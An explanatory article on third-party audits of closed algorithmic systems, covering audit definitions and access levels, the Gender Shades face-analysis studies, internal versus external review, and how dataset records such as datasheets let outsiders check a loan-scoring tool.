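# Third-party audits of closed algorithmic systems and the documentation they depend on

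## What a third-party audit is and why some systems are hard to inspect

A third-party audit of an algorithmic system is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the organisations that develop, sell and use the system. Banks, employers, hospitals, welfare offices and courts use algorithmic systems to score, rank or make decisions about people. A few companies also build general-purpose AI models, which other businesses put into their products. Most of these systems are closed, meaning outsiders cannot see the data behind them, the model itself or the rules for using its output. Someone who loses a loan or a job interview to such a system has no way to check whether it treated them properly, and a journalist or a court is often no better placed. An audit can help because an independent examiner gets some form of access, tests the system and reports a finding that other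 people can use.

### Audits and their neighbours

ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria (reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry). ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list laws and regulations, published standards and an organisation's own policies among the possible sources of these criteria. An auditor might therefore check a hiring tool against a discrimination statute, or an AI company against the safety policy on its website.

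Audits are usually classified by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the organisation's own staff examine its system. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) cites Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a contractor or customer with a business tie to the organisation. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the organisation. In all three, the organisation under examination is called the auditee.

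People disagree about where second-party audits end and third-party audits begin. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) counts auditors as third parties only if they have no contract with the developer. By that definition, the big consulting firms are second parties, while journalists, academics, regulators and campaigners are third parties. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) describes an older, nearly opposite convention, in which a third-party auditor is someone a client hires specifically to do the audit, typically against existing standards. Under that convention, a newspaper investigation is not an audit.

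Pymetrics, which screens job candidates for employers, funded an examination of its own software by two researchers working as contractors, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. When the company marketed the work as a third-party audit, many researchers in the field objected in an open letter, according to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Under the definition at the start of this section, it was a second-party audit, regardless of its technical quality.

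People also use "audit" for several related activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it. Measuring how often a bank's loan model wrongly predicts default is an evaluation in this sense. It becomes part of an audit when the auditor compares that error rate with a limit in a law, a standard or the bank's own policy.

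An impact assessment starts from a more open question, roughly "what could this system do to people, and is that acceptable?" Raji and colleagues note that the organisation usually conducts the assessment itself, and that the assessment can cover trade-offs that no test of the product would measure. An external audit has to be more definite. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2024 proposal for audits modelled on financial audits, holds that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, because other people are expected to act on the result.

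Before issuing a certificate, a certifying body examines a product or organisation to check that it meets the criteria. ISO classes this examination as a third-party audit. The certificate is no more reliable than that examination, and a system that has changed since then may no longer meet the criteria.

### Who holds what: a loan-scoring tool

Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring tool from a software vendor. The vendor is the developer, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool. Loan applicants are the affected people. A financial regulator supervises the bank, though perhaps not the vendor. The auditor comes from outside both companies.

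The auditor may want to examine the dataset, the model or the decision system. The dataset is the file of past borrowers and their repayment histories that the vendor used to build the tool. The model is the software that turns an application into a score. The vendor holds both, and the bank has probably never seen the model's inner workings. The decision system combines the model with the bank's cut-off score, its rules for exceptions and the loan officers who can overrule the result. The bank controls every part of this system except the model, and the vendor may know little about those parts.

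This division of knowledge matters because an auditor who examines only the vendor's software can't tell how much approval rates differ between groups, which also depends on the cut-off score the bank chooses. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group, 60 score above 650 and 40 score above 700. In the second, 50 score above 650 and 20 score above 700. If the bank lends to everyone above 650, the approval rates differ by ten percentage points. If it raises the cut-off to 700, the gap doubles to twenty points, even though the model is the same.

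*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) over the confidence threshold used to test Amazon's face-recognition product. In the ACLU's test, the product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99% threshold the company recommends for public-safety uses. The ACLU answered that it had used 80% because that was the default setting, and so probably what customers used. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing a system as people actually operate it. They also cite evidence that judges follow risk scores inconsistently, which can reintroduce bias after the software has produced a score.

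### Where the opacity comes from

An opaque system is one whose data, workings or use outsiders cannot inspect. The most obvious cause is commercial secrecy, which is older than machine learning. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the American Airlines reservation system that travel agents across the United States were using by the mid-1970s. American's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, and chose display rules that favoured the airline's own flights. Agents and competitors eventually worked out that the flight listed first was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of reservation systems to disclose, to anyone who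 asked, the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each.

Disclosure worked as a remedy there because a person could read a list of criteria and weights. It does much less for a modern machine-learning model, which may consist of billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Publishing those numbers would not tell applicants why the bank rejected them. Testing from outside also has limits. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. Sandvig and colleagues note that on platforms that tailor results to each user, one person's experiments show very little about what everyone else sees.

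A system can also be hard to inspect because an organisation uses it only internally. An applicant may not know that a bank uses a score or where it set the cut-off. Developers at the leading AI companies may also run a model internally without releasing it, and tests of public products cannot cover such a model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments of these companies still relied on public information and publicly available products.

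Some of the secrecy is justified. AI companies withhold details of how their models might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, since those details could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues favor auditors over simple disclosure largely because an auditor can read confidential material and publish only the conclusions.

### Kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. For the loan tool, that means submitting invented applications and recording the scores. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and internal values, and usually retrain the model a little to see what changes. Specialists use the term grey-box access for the range of partial access between the two.

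Outside-the-box access, a term introduced by Casper and colleagues, covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of how the deployer uses the model, and the developer's own test results. It also includes interviews with staff. At the bank, this access would reveal the cut-off score, which even full white-box access to the vendor's model would not.

The term "white-box access" has no settled meaning. Brundage and colleagues include training data in it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as typically excluding training data. An audit report that claims "white-box access" without listing what the auditor saw is therefore hard to interpret.

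### From paired testers to legal mandates

Much of the method behind third-party audits comes from research on racial discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination in their own communities. They had no civil rights statutes to invoke and had to rely on persuasion. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies with paired testers. Researchers matched two people as closely as they could, except for race, had both enquire about housing, and compared how landlords and agents treated them.

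Later researchers moved to written applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. In one well-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés that varied systematically. Employers called back Black applicants much less often than comparable white ones. But most studies of this kind miss discrimination that happens after the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 such hiring studies, only 13 of which tracked job offers. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

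In the 2010s academics and journalists applied the method to software. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed a programme of "algorithm audits" of internet platforms. They noted that the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of them important individually, whereas algorithm auditors would usually accuse or clear one particular company. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, audited a tool from the company Northpointe that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants.

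Tests like these can reveal a bad result without showing its cause. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed standard records for developers to keep and outsiders to read, notably datasheets for datasets and model cards for models.

New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The EU's AI Act provides for a check, called a conformity assessment, on high-risk systems before they go on sale. Hartmann and colleagues class this as mainly self-assessment. They also criticise the act for giving researchers and civil society groups no right to access models or data.

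### What auditors said about their own field in 2022

By then, lawmakers were asking for audits from a profession that had not agreed on how to do them. The best evidence of this is the field scan in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. Costanza-Chock and colleagues compiled a list of 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or directly related to algorithmic audits. They interviewed ten leaders in the field, used the interviews to design an anonymous survey, and sent it to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had personally taken part in an audit; 12 identified themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party.

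Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own, often for a particular kind of system, and 38% used none of the ready-made audit tools listed in the survey. An internal audit lead at a social media company told the interviewers, "There are literally no standards". Most respondents (75%) called regulation of audits absent or barely present, and 1% called it sufficient.

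The auditors also varied in what they examined. Roughly three quarters checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, and about as many checked the quality of its training data. Only about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Two audits of the same hiring tool could therefore examine quite different things, and a customer would struggle to find out because few auditors published anything. Of the 43 auditors asked in the survey for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation of any kind and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

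Fifty-eight percent of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, while no first-party auditors did. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

Several of the survey's questions about practice drew only 43 to 46 answers, so the 7% with a standard framework is probably three or four auditors. The survey was in English, and 90 of its responses came from the United States, compared with one each from Africa, Asia and South America. It also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically seek out community-led work. I would not rely on the difference between 50% and 58%, but the lack of shared standards is hard to attribute to sampling, because it appears so strongly in both the interviews and the survey.

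Almost all respondents (95%) said the law should require audits, but they split 47% to 53% over whether regulation should define an audit explicitly or only supply standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit company Parity, feared that a vague requirement would bring a rush of disingenuous firms offering to satisfy it. Cathy O'Neil, head of the audit firm ORCAA, worried that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. Formal accreditation of auditors might have helped resolve this disagreement, but it was among the least popular proposals in the survey, and 75 respondents ranked it last.

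## When review by the developer itself is not enough

Almost everyone who answered that 2022 survey wanted the law to require audits, but their own work involved auditing, so their support is limited evidence that it should. The popular case for outside scrutiny relies on analogy. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are fit to fly, and that public companies cannot declare their own accounts clean. The analogy is fair up to a point, but it combines several arguments of different strength, some of which support a remedy short of an independent auditor.

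### Conflict of interest

The company that decides whether a system is good enough to sell also earns the money from selling it. At the leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, the same organisation is trying to improve its models, release them quickly and hold its market position, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The results can be skewed without anyone lying, because a manager can choose, from several defensible ways of testing a product, one that makes it look good.

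In 2018 IBM reported that its software for labelling faces as male or female misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women. Outside researchers tested the product that August and found an error rate of 16.97%. IBM had used its own replica of the researchers' test and counted only answers that cleared a 99% confidence threshold, while the researchers counted every answer. Neither figure is false, but a customer who relies on every answer will see an error rate much closer to the researchers' figure.

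A conflict of interest gives a company a motive to test badly, but it doesn't prove that the company did. Not every outsider is a suitable replacement, either. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors when they collapsed, and Brundage and colleagues cite both cases in warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors they select. Even well-regarded outside work, such as the review by the nonprofit METR of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, has depended on the company's willingness to grant access.

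### Facts that a company cannot publish

Developers of the most capable AI models cannot publish everything to let readers check their self-assessments, because weapons-related details must stay secret. Brundage and colleagues add that most readers could not interpret the rest without expert help. Experts also struggle to assess published results, which seldom include the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, makes a similar complaint about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Developers cite their internal red teaming as proof of safety but release nothing that would let a government or a researcher repeat it.

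The case for having an auditor read confidential material depends on how strong the reasons are for keeping it confidential. Without good reasons, the material could be published instead. Publication worked for airline reservation systems, whose ranking criteria anyone could read. The bank in the earlier loan example could publish its approval rates for each group of applicants without revealing anything about the vendor's model.

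When a third party audits a closed system, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the company. They cannot check the auditor's conclusions, because those rest on the same undisclosed material as the company's claims. They are better off only if the auditor has more to lose by being wrong than by displeasing the company.

### Whose problems a review looks for

Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies algorithmic accountability, criticizes internal reviews for concentrating on the people who will use a system. The intended user of a face-recognition tool might be a police department, while a person it misidentifies is not a user and may have no contact with the company that made it. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji adds that companies rarely publish their internal audits and have often given out misleading information about their systems. Independent auditors often represent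 the affected group and can design tests for that group's particular concerns.

Raji offers this as an observation about the industry and doesn't count how many internal reviews considered affected people. It is plausible, but it describes a habit that companies can change. An outsider can have the same narrow view. If a police department hires an independent firm to check how often its tool finds the right suspect, the firm may never speak to anyone the tool wrongly flagged. The argument supports giving affected people some say over what gets tested, which independence from the developer makes easier but doesn't guarantee.

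### What a different team notices

People who have built something together tend to stop seeing its flaws. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. They also cite some direct evidence from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested certain AI models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An auditor who works with several companies can also carry lessons from one to the next.

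A different team within the company could provide some of the benefit of fresh eyes without being independent, so that benefit alone doesn't justify bringing in a third party. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders are necessary for some tests on highly specialised or classified subjects, because the developer may lack the data or expertise. For example, a company worried that its model could help with weapons design may need a government laboratory to judge how good the model's answers are.

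*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems (2026)* describes a prototype process based on interviews with everyone involved in a system. It reports early evidence that the process finds problems specific to the system under review. To show that an outside reviewer was necessary, someone would have to run an internal review of the same systems and see what it missed.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

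The best-known evidence on whether outsiders find faults, and whether companies then fix them, comes from face analysis. In April and May 2017, two researchers tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision company, sold these products as online services, so the researchers needed no special access. The companies' documentation did not describe the training data or report accuracy on the existing benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) for this task.

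In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist gave each face a definitive rating on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers classed the lower three points as lighter and the upper three as darker. They could then compare four groups, which were darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

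Across all the faces, the products were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, which a company might well have thought good enough to sell. But every product did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The older test sets would have hidden much of this. With the mix of faces in the more skewed one, Microsoft's error rates for the four groups would average about 2.7%, compared with 6.3% on the new set. A company that tested its own product in the usual way, and looked only at the average, had little chance of noticing how much worse it did on darker-skinned women.

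Image quality could have explained the gap in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. On these, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Although this subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women and about 154 darker-skinned ones, the result makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. The comparison does not identify the cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data.

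The researchers sent the three companies the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and the names became public the following February. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each product got wrong.

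| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |

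At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the improvement did not come with worse results for other people. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

The evidence does not establish that being named in Gender Shades caused the companies to improve, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, performed in 2017. If Amazon's product was getting half of darker-skinned women wrong that year, it also improved a great deal without appearing in the study. Kairos is a poor comparison for another reason, because its founder had read Gender Shades and responded to it in public. The study also named only three companies, which the researchers had picked partly for their size and market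 share. Companies like that may update their products faster whatever anyone publishes.

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is decent evidence that the audit had some influence. The study design can't show how much, or whether the companies updated their systems because of the test itself, the bad press or seeing competitors on the same list.

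The companies may also have improved more on the test than on the underlying problem. The researchers had not released their photographs, but their published paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms, including many that performed a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company could therefore fix the fault an auditor had measured and leave related faults in place.

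The products that both studies tested have since changed many times or disappeared, and IBM announced its exit from the facial-recognition market in 2020. None of the error rates describes anything a customer could buy today. The studies remain useful as a documented case in which outsiders with no privileged access found a large fault that the sellers had not disclosed.

### The case for insiders

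A year before arguing for third-party access, Raji helped write one of the most detailed proposals for internal audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written by a team mostly from Google, starts from two advantages that a developer's employees have. They can see the training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies often guard as trade secrets. They can also act before release, whereas external audits tend to come after a system has harmed someone. An employee who finds a fault need not disclose it outside the company, so colleagues may speak more freely.

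Their proposed audit has five stages. In scoping, the audit team reviews what the product is for and whom it might affect. In mapping, it identifies who built each part, interviews them, and starts a list of possible failures and their consequences. The team then collects the documents that should exist by this point, including records of the data and the model, and can require the engineers to write any that are missing. In testing, it gives the system inputs meant to trigger the listed failures and ranks each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, the team compares the results with the company's declared principles, and the audit ends with a plan for repairs or a decision to stop.

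Raji and colleagues work through two invented cases. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, they find that it may fail autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The company might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other case is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues think the company might have to cancel this project. Cancelling is harder if an outside auditor recommends it after launch.

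The cases are invented, so they show how an internal audit could work but provide no evidence that one has worked. The audit also measures a product against principles the company chose, so vague principles will produce a vague audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and the audit could turn into reputation management. They note that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are one part of a larger system of checks.

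Internal reviewers' advantages are also less exclusive than they seemed in 2020. British and American government teams have tested models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues, a few outside evaluations have drawn on internal documents. An outsider with early access and the right documents can see much of what an employee sees. But the company decides whether to provide them, unless a law or regulator requires it to.

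Hardly anyone now defends internal audit as a complete substitute for external audit. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement (2026)*, a proposal for auditing the AI systems that US government agencies use, calls internal audit "necessary but not sufficient" and would add external government auditors. Internal audits also make external ones cheaper because they produce documents that outsiders can check.

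### Cost, secrets and false comfort

Outside audits cost money, and Brundage and colleagues accept that they cost more the more certainty the auditor seeks. When audits are voluntary, careless companies avoid the expense and make claims similar to those of the careful companies that pay for them. But one audit can serve many customers. If twenty banks buy the same loan-scoring tool, a single credible audit of the vendor's part could spare each of them an investigation that most lack the staff to carry out. This is a good argument, though such an audit would not examine each bank's own cut-off and exceptions.

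Any outsider who sees a company's secrets might leak them, and for a leading AI company the risks include theft of the model itself. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers and security firms hired to break into their systems. An audit also exposes far less than publication would, so secrecy is an even stronger objection to transparency than to audits. If both are unacceptable, the public can rely only on what the company says about itself.

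The objection that audits give false comfort is harder to answer. Suppose 20 of the 100 loan-scoring tools on the market have a serious fault, and the banks' own checks catch half of these, leaving 10 faulty tools in use. A weak audit is then introduced that catches only 5 of the 20. If the banks rely on its certificates and stop checking for themselves, 15 faulty tools stay in use, which is worse than having no audit. If they keep checking, and their checks also catch half of the faults the audit missed, only 7 or 8 remain. Whether a weak audit helps or harms therefore depends on whether customers keep doing their own checks. Unfortunately, the main saving that audits offer customers comes from not having to do them.

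The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, broadly sees value in outside assessment. But in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed system of audits could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's hiring-tool law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In a companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the centre adds that it remains very difficult to build tests that measure what the assessor intends, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

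These difficulties are a reason to be modest about what an audit certifies, but they don't favor internal review, because a company's own testers face them equally. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits can decay into "compliance theater". They point to financial auditing, where much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. They propose grading audits by how much certainty each one provides, and having governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Neither remedy is in place across the AI industry, so they don't yet answer the objection in practice.

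LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The companies' interest could mean that they accept the case for scrutiny, but also that they want to help design the tests.

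### Which systems need an outside auditor

Raji and colleagues deliberately left open which systems deserve a full audit. Auditing every system would cost too much and could spread competent auditors too thin.

Whether a system needs outside review depends largely on its use. Raji and colleagues explain that medical-device regulators already take this approach, placing tongue depressors in the lowest risk class and deep brain implants in the highest, and that the same image-recognition algorithm could need very different scrutiny depending on whether it looks for cats or tumours. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would focus review on systems that affect many people, strongly influence high-stakes decisions, or operate in sensitive areas such as policing, immigration and public benefits. A child-abuse screening tool used in one county affects few families, but its mistakes are grave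 enough to justify an audit.

Someone independent should review a system before release if its mistakes would be hard to reverse. A family that the authorities have wrongly separated can't get the lost months back, and a company whose model has been stolen can't recall the copies. When mistakes are easy to reverse, it may be reasonable to release the system, watch for complaints and correct it. A photo booth customer can try again, and a rejected borrower can apply to another bank, at least if the other banks don't use the same tool.

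Waiting for complaints works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. The photo-booth customer can tell at once, but a rejected borrower doesn't know whether an identical applicant from another group would have got the loan. Such discrimination shows up only when someone compares many cases, and the people with the most reason to compare them don't have the records. The harder it is for people to notice the errors that harm them, the weaker the case for leaving oversight to the developer and its customers, even when each error is modest.

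Finally, an audit may be unnecessary if published facts could settle the dispute. They could not do so for an AI company's safeguards against weapons misuse, because those have to stay partly secret. They might be enough for the bank if the only question is whether it approves one group of applicants less often than another. The bank can publish the number of applications and approvals in each group, and anyone can calculate the approval rates. An outsider would then only need to check those counts against the bank's records.

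## Writing a dataset record that an outsider can check

Anyone who wants to check a bank's approval counts against its records has to know what the records mean, and a spreadsheet of past loans isn't enough to tell them. A column headed "bad" could mean that the borrower missed one payment or went bankrupt. If an engineer deleted 12,000 rows three years ago, nobody can tell from the rows that remain. The people who built the file use a dataset record to write these things down before they forget them or change jobs.

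The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

### The datasheet part by part

The 2021 version of *Datasheets for Datasets* contains 57 questions in seven parts, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. The wording discourages a bare yes or no. For example, a creator who reports that some rows lack information should also describe what is missing and why.

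The questions are mainly for people who make datasets or choose between them. Each part also gives an auditor something to test, although the questions were not designed as an audit plan.

| Part (number of questions) | Main contents | Audit test it makes possible | What the auditor cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation (4) | Purpose, creators, funders | Compare the original purpose with the present one | Whether the data suits its present use, and who had a stake in its contents |
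| Composition (16) | What a row represents, number of rows, labels, missing values, known errors, groups of people, sensitive data | Recount rows, gaps and group sizes, and compare them with the population the system serves | Whether the file is complete, and whether each group is large enough to compare |
| Collection (12) | Sources, sampling method, dates, collectors and their pay, notice and consent | Trace a sample of rows back to their sources, and read the consent notices | Whether results apply to people outside the file, and whether those in it agreed |
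| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (4) | Changes to the data, whether the raw data survives, the software used | Rerun the cleaning on the raw data and compare the result with the file | What the labels measure, and whether a pattern comes from the world or from the cleaning |
| Uses (6) | Past uses, possible uses, uses to avoid | Compare the auditee's use with the creators' warnings | Whether the auditee ignored a known limit or nobody had noticed it |
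| Distribution (7) | Recipients, licence, outside restrictions | Compare the licence with what the auditee does with the data | Whether the auditee may use the data at all |
| Maintenance (8) | Maintainer, corrections, updates, retention limits, old versions | Match the version that trained the model to an archived copy | Whether a fault in the file is also in the model |

The part on preprocessing has only four questions, but it may be the most useful part for an auditor. If the creators kept the raw data and the cleaning software, the auditor can rerun the cleaning and check whether it produces the same file, instead of relying on the creators' description.

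Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over about two years and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid an early version's separate part on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers spread those questions through the other parts. On lawyers' advice, they also dropped questions that asked directly whether a dataset complied with regulations. Creators now report, for example, whether the people in the data were notified, and give the exact wording of the notice. This happens to suit an audit, in which the auditee should supply the facts and the auditor should judge whether the law was followed.

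The party that writes the record has an interest in how the dataset looks. A vendor that wants to sell its tool, for example, has little reason to detail the rows it removed. In a January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets", Gebru and colleagues stated that datasheets are not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. The published version lacks that sentence, but the point still holds.

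A datasheet helps an outsider to the extent that a check could show its claims to be false. Several tests could refute "The file has 50,000 rows, 5,000 of them from group B, and we deleted 12,000 rows for lack of a credit history", but none could refute "the data is diverse and of high quality". Precise claims carry more risk for the company, though. The 2020 draft warned that the information in a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk, including by accidentally revealing proprietary information. A cautious legal department will prefer vague claims unless a customer, an auditor or a law requires precise ones.

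### A loan file with three gaps

Suppose the vendor in the earlier loan example trained its tool on a file of 50,000 past loan decisions. The vendor gives the auditor the file and a one-page record listing the number of rows, the years covered and the columns. The record omits how the vendor made the labels, which applicants it excluded, and which version of the file it used for training.

Each row has a label, "good" or "bad", which the model learned to predict. The bank approved 40,000 of the applications, and 2,000 of those borrowers later defaulted. It rejected the other 10,000, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid, but the vendor labelled them anyway. If it marked them all "bad", the model has partly learned to imitate the bank's past loan decisions. The table shows how much the labelling rule matters when the bank rejected group B more often.

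| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the file | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejected | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 37,000 | 3,000 |
| Approved and later defaulted | 1,850 | 150 |
| "Bad" share, counting only approved borrowers who defaulted | 5% | 5% |
| "Bad" share, counting rejected applicants as well | 22% | 43% |

The two groups look equally risky under one rule, but group B looks about twice as risky under the other. An auditor who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the tool predicts repayment or past rejection, so its accuracy figure means very little. If the file includes the bank's original decisions, the auditor might notice that every rejected applicant has a "bad" label. A subtler rule, such as estimating labels with another model, would be much harder to spot. Even the equal 5% rates come only from people the bank chose to lend to, so they are weak evidence about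 applicants in general.

The vendor also dropped 12,000 of the original 62,000 applications, all from people with no credit history. Of these, 8,000 came from group A and 4,000 from group B, or 15% of group A's applications and 44% of group B's. The auditor sees the remaining 5,000 people from group B and may reasonably consider that enough for a test. But the test can't support any conclusion about applicants without a credit history, and nothing in the file would prompt the auditor to ask about them.

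The missing version number also prevents the auditor from knowing which file the vendor used to train the model. The vendor's archive holds files from March, June and November, and the auditor received the November one, in which the vendor had corrected 1,500 labels. If the vendor trained the model on the March file, the model learned from the uncorrected labels. The auditor therefore can't blame the model's behaviour on a fault in the November file, or clear the model because that file appears to have no errors. Tests on held-back data are also unreliable. If the auditor sets aside 10,000 rows for a test and the model was trained on those rows, it will do better on them than on new applicants.

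Even with all three gaps, black-box tests might reveal a difference between groups, but the auditor would struggle to trace it to the data.

The vendor could fill the gaps in less than a page by writing down the labelling rule, counting exclusions by reason and group, and including a hash of the training file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the string. The vendor should store the hash with the model on the day of training, because a hash calculated the week before the audit proves only what the file looked like that week.

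The exclusion count is the hardest item to verify because the excluded rows have been deleted. But the bank received the applications and should have its own log. If the log lists 62,000 applications and the vendor reports only 55,000, the auditor knows that 7,000 are unaccounted for. A second source of this kind is the best safeguard against self-serving records.

The example assumes that the file records each applicant's group, but many files don't. *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that finding bias often requires demographic labels, which creators may lack for privacy or other reasons. Aggregate figures are a partial substitute. The 2020 draft cites a collection of Enron emails that has no demographic details for individual employees, although figures exist for the whole workforce. Such totals let an auditor check whether a group is under-represented, but not whether the model makes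 more mistakes about its members. For that, the auditor needs each person's group, perhaps in a separate file that only the auditor can open. The public record can then give counts without exposing any row.

### Shorter formats and machine-readable records

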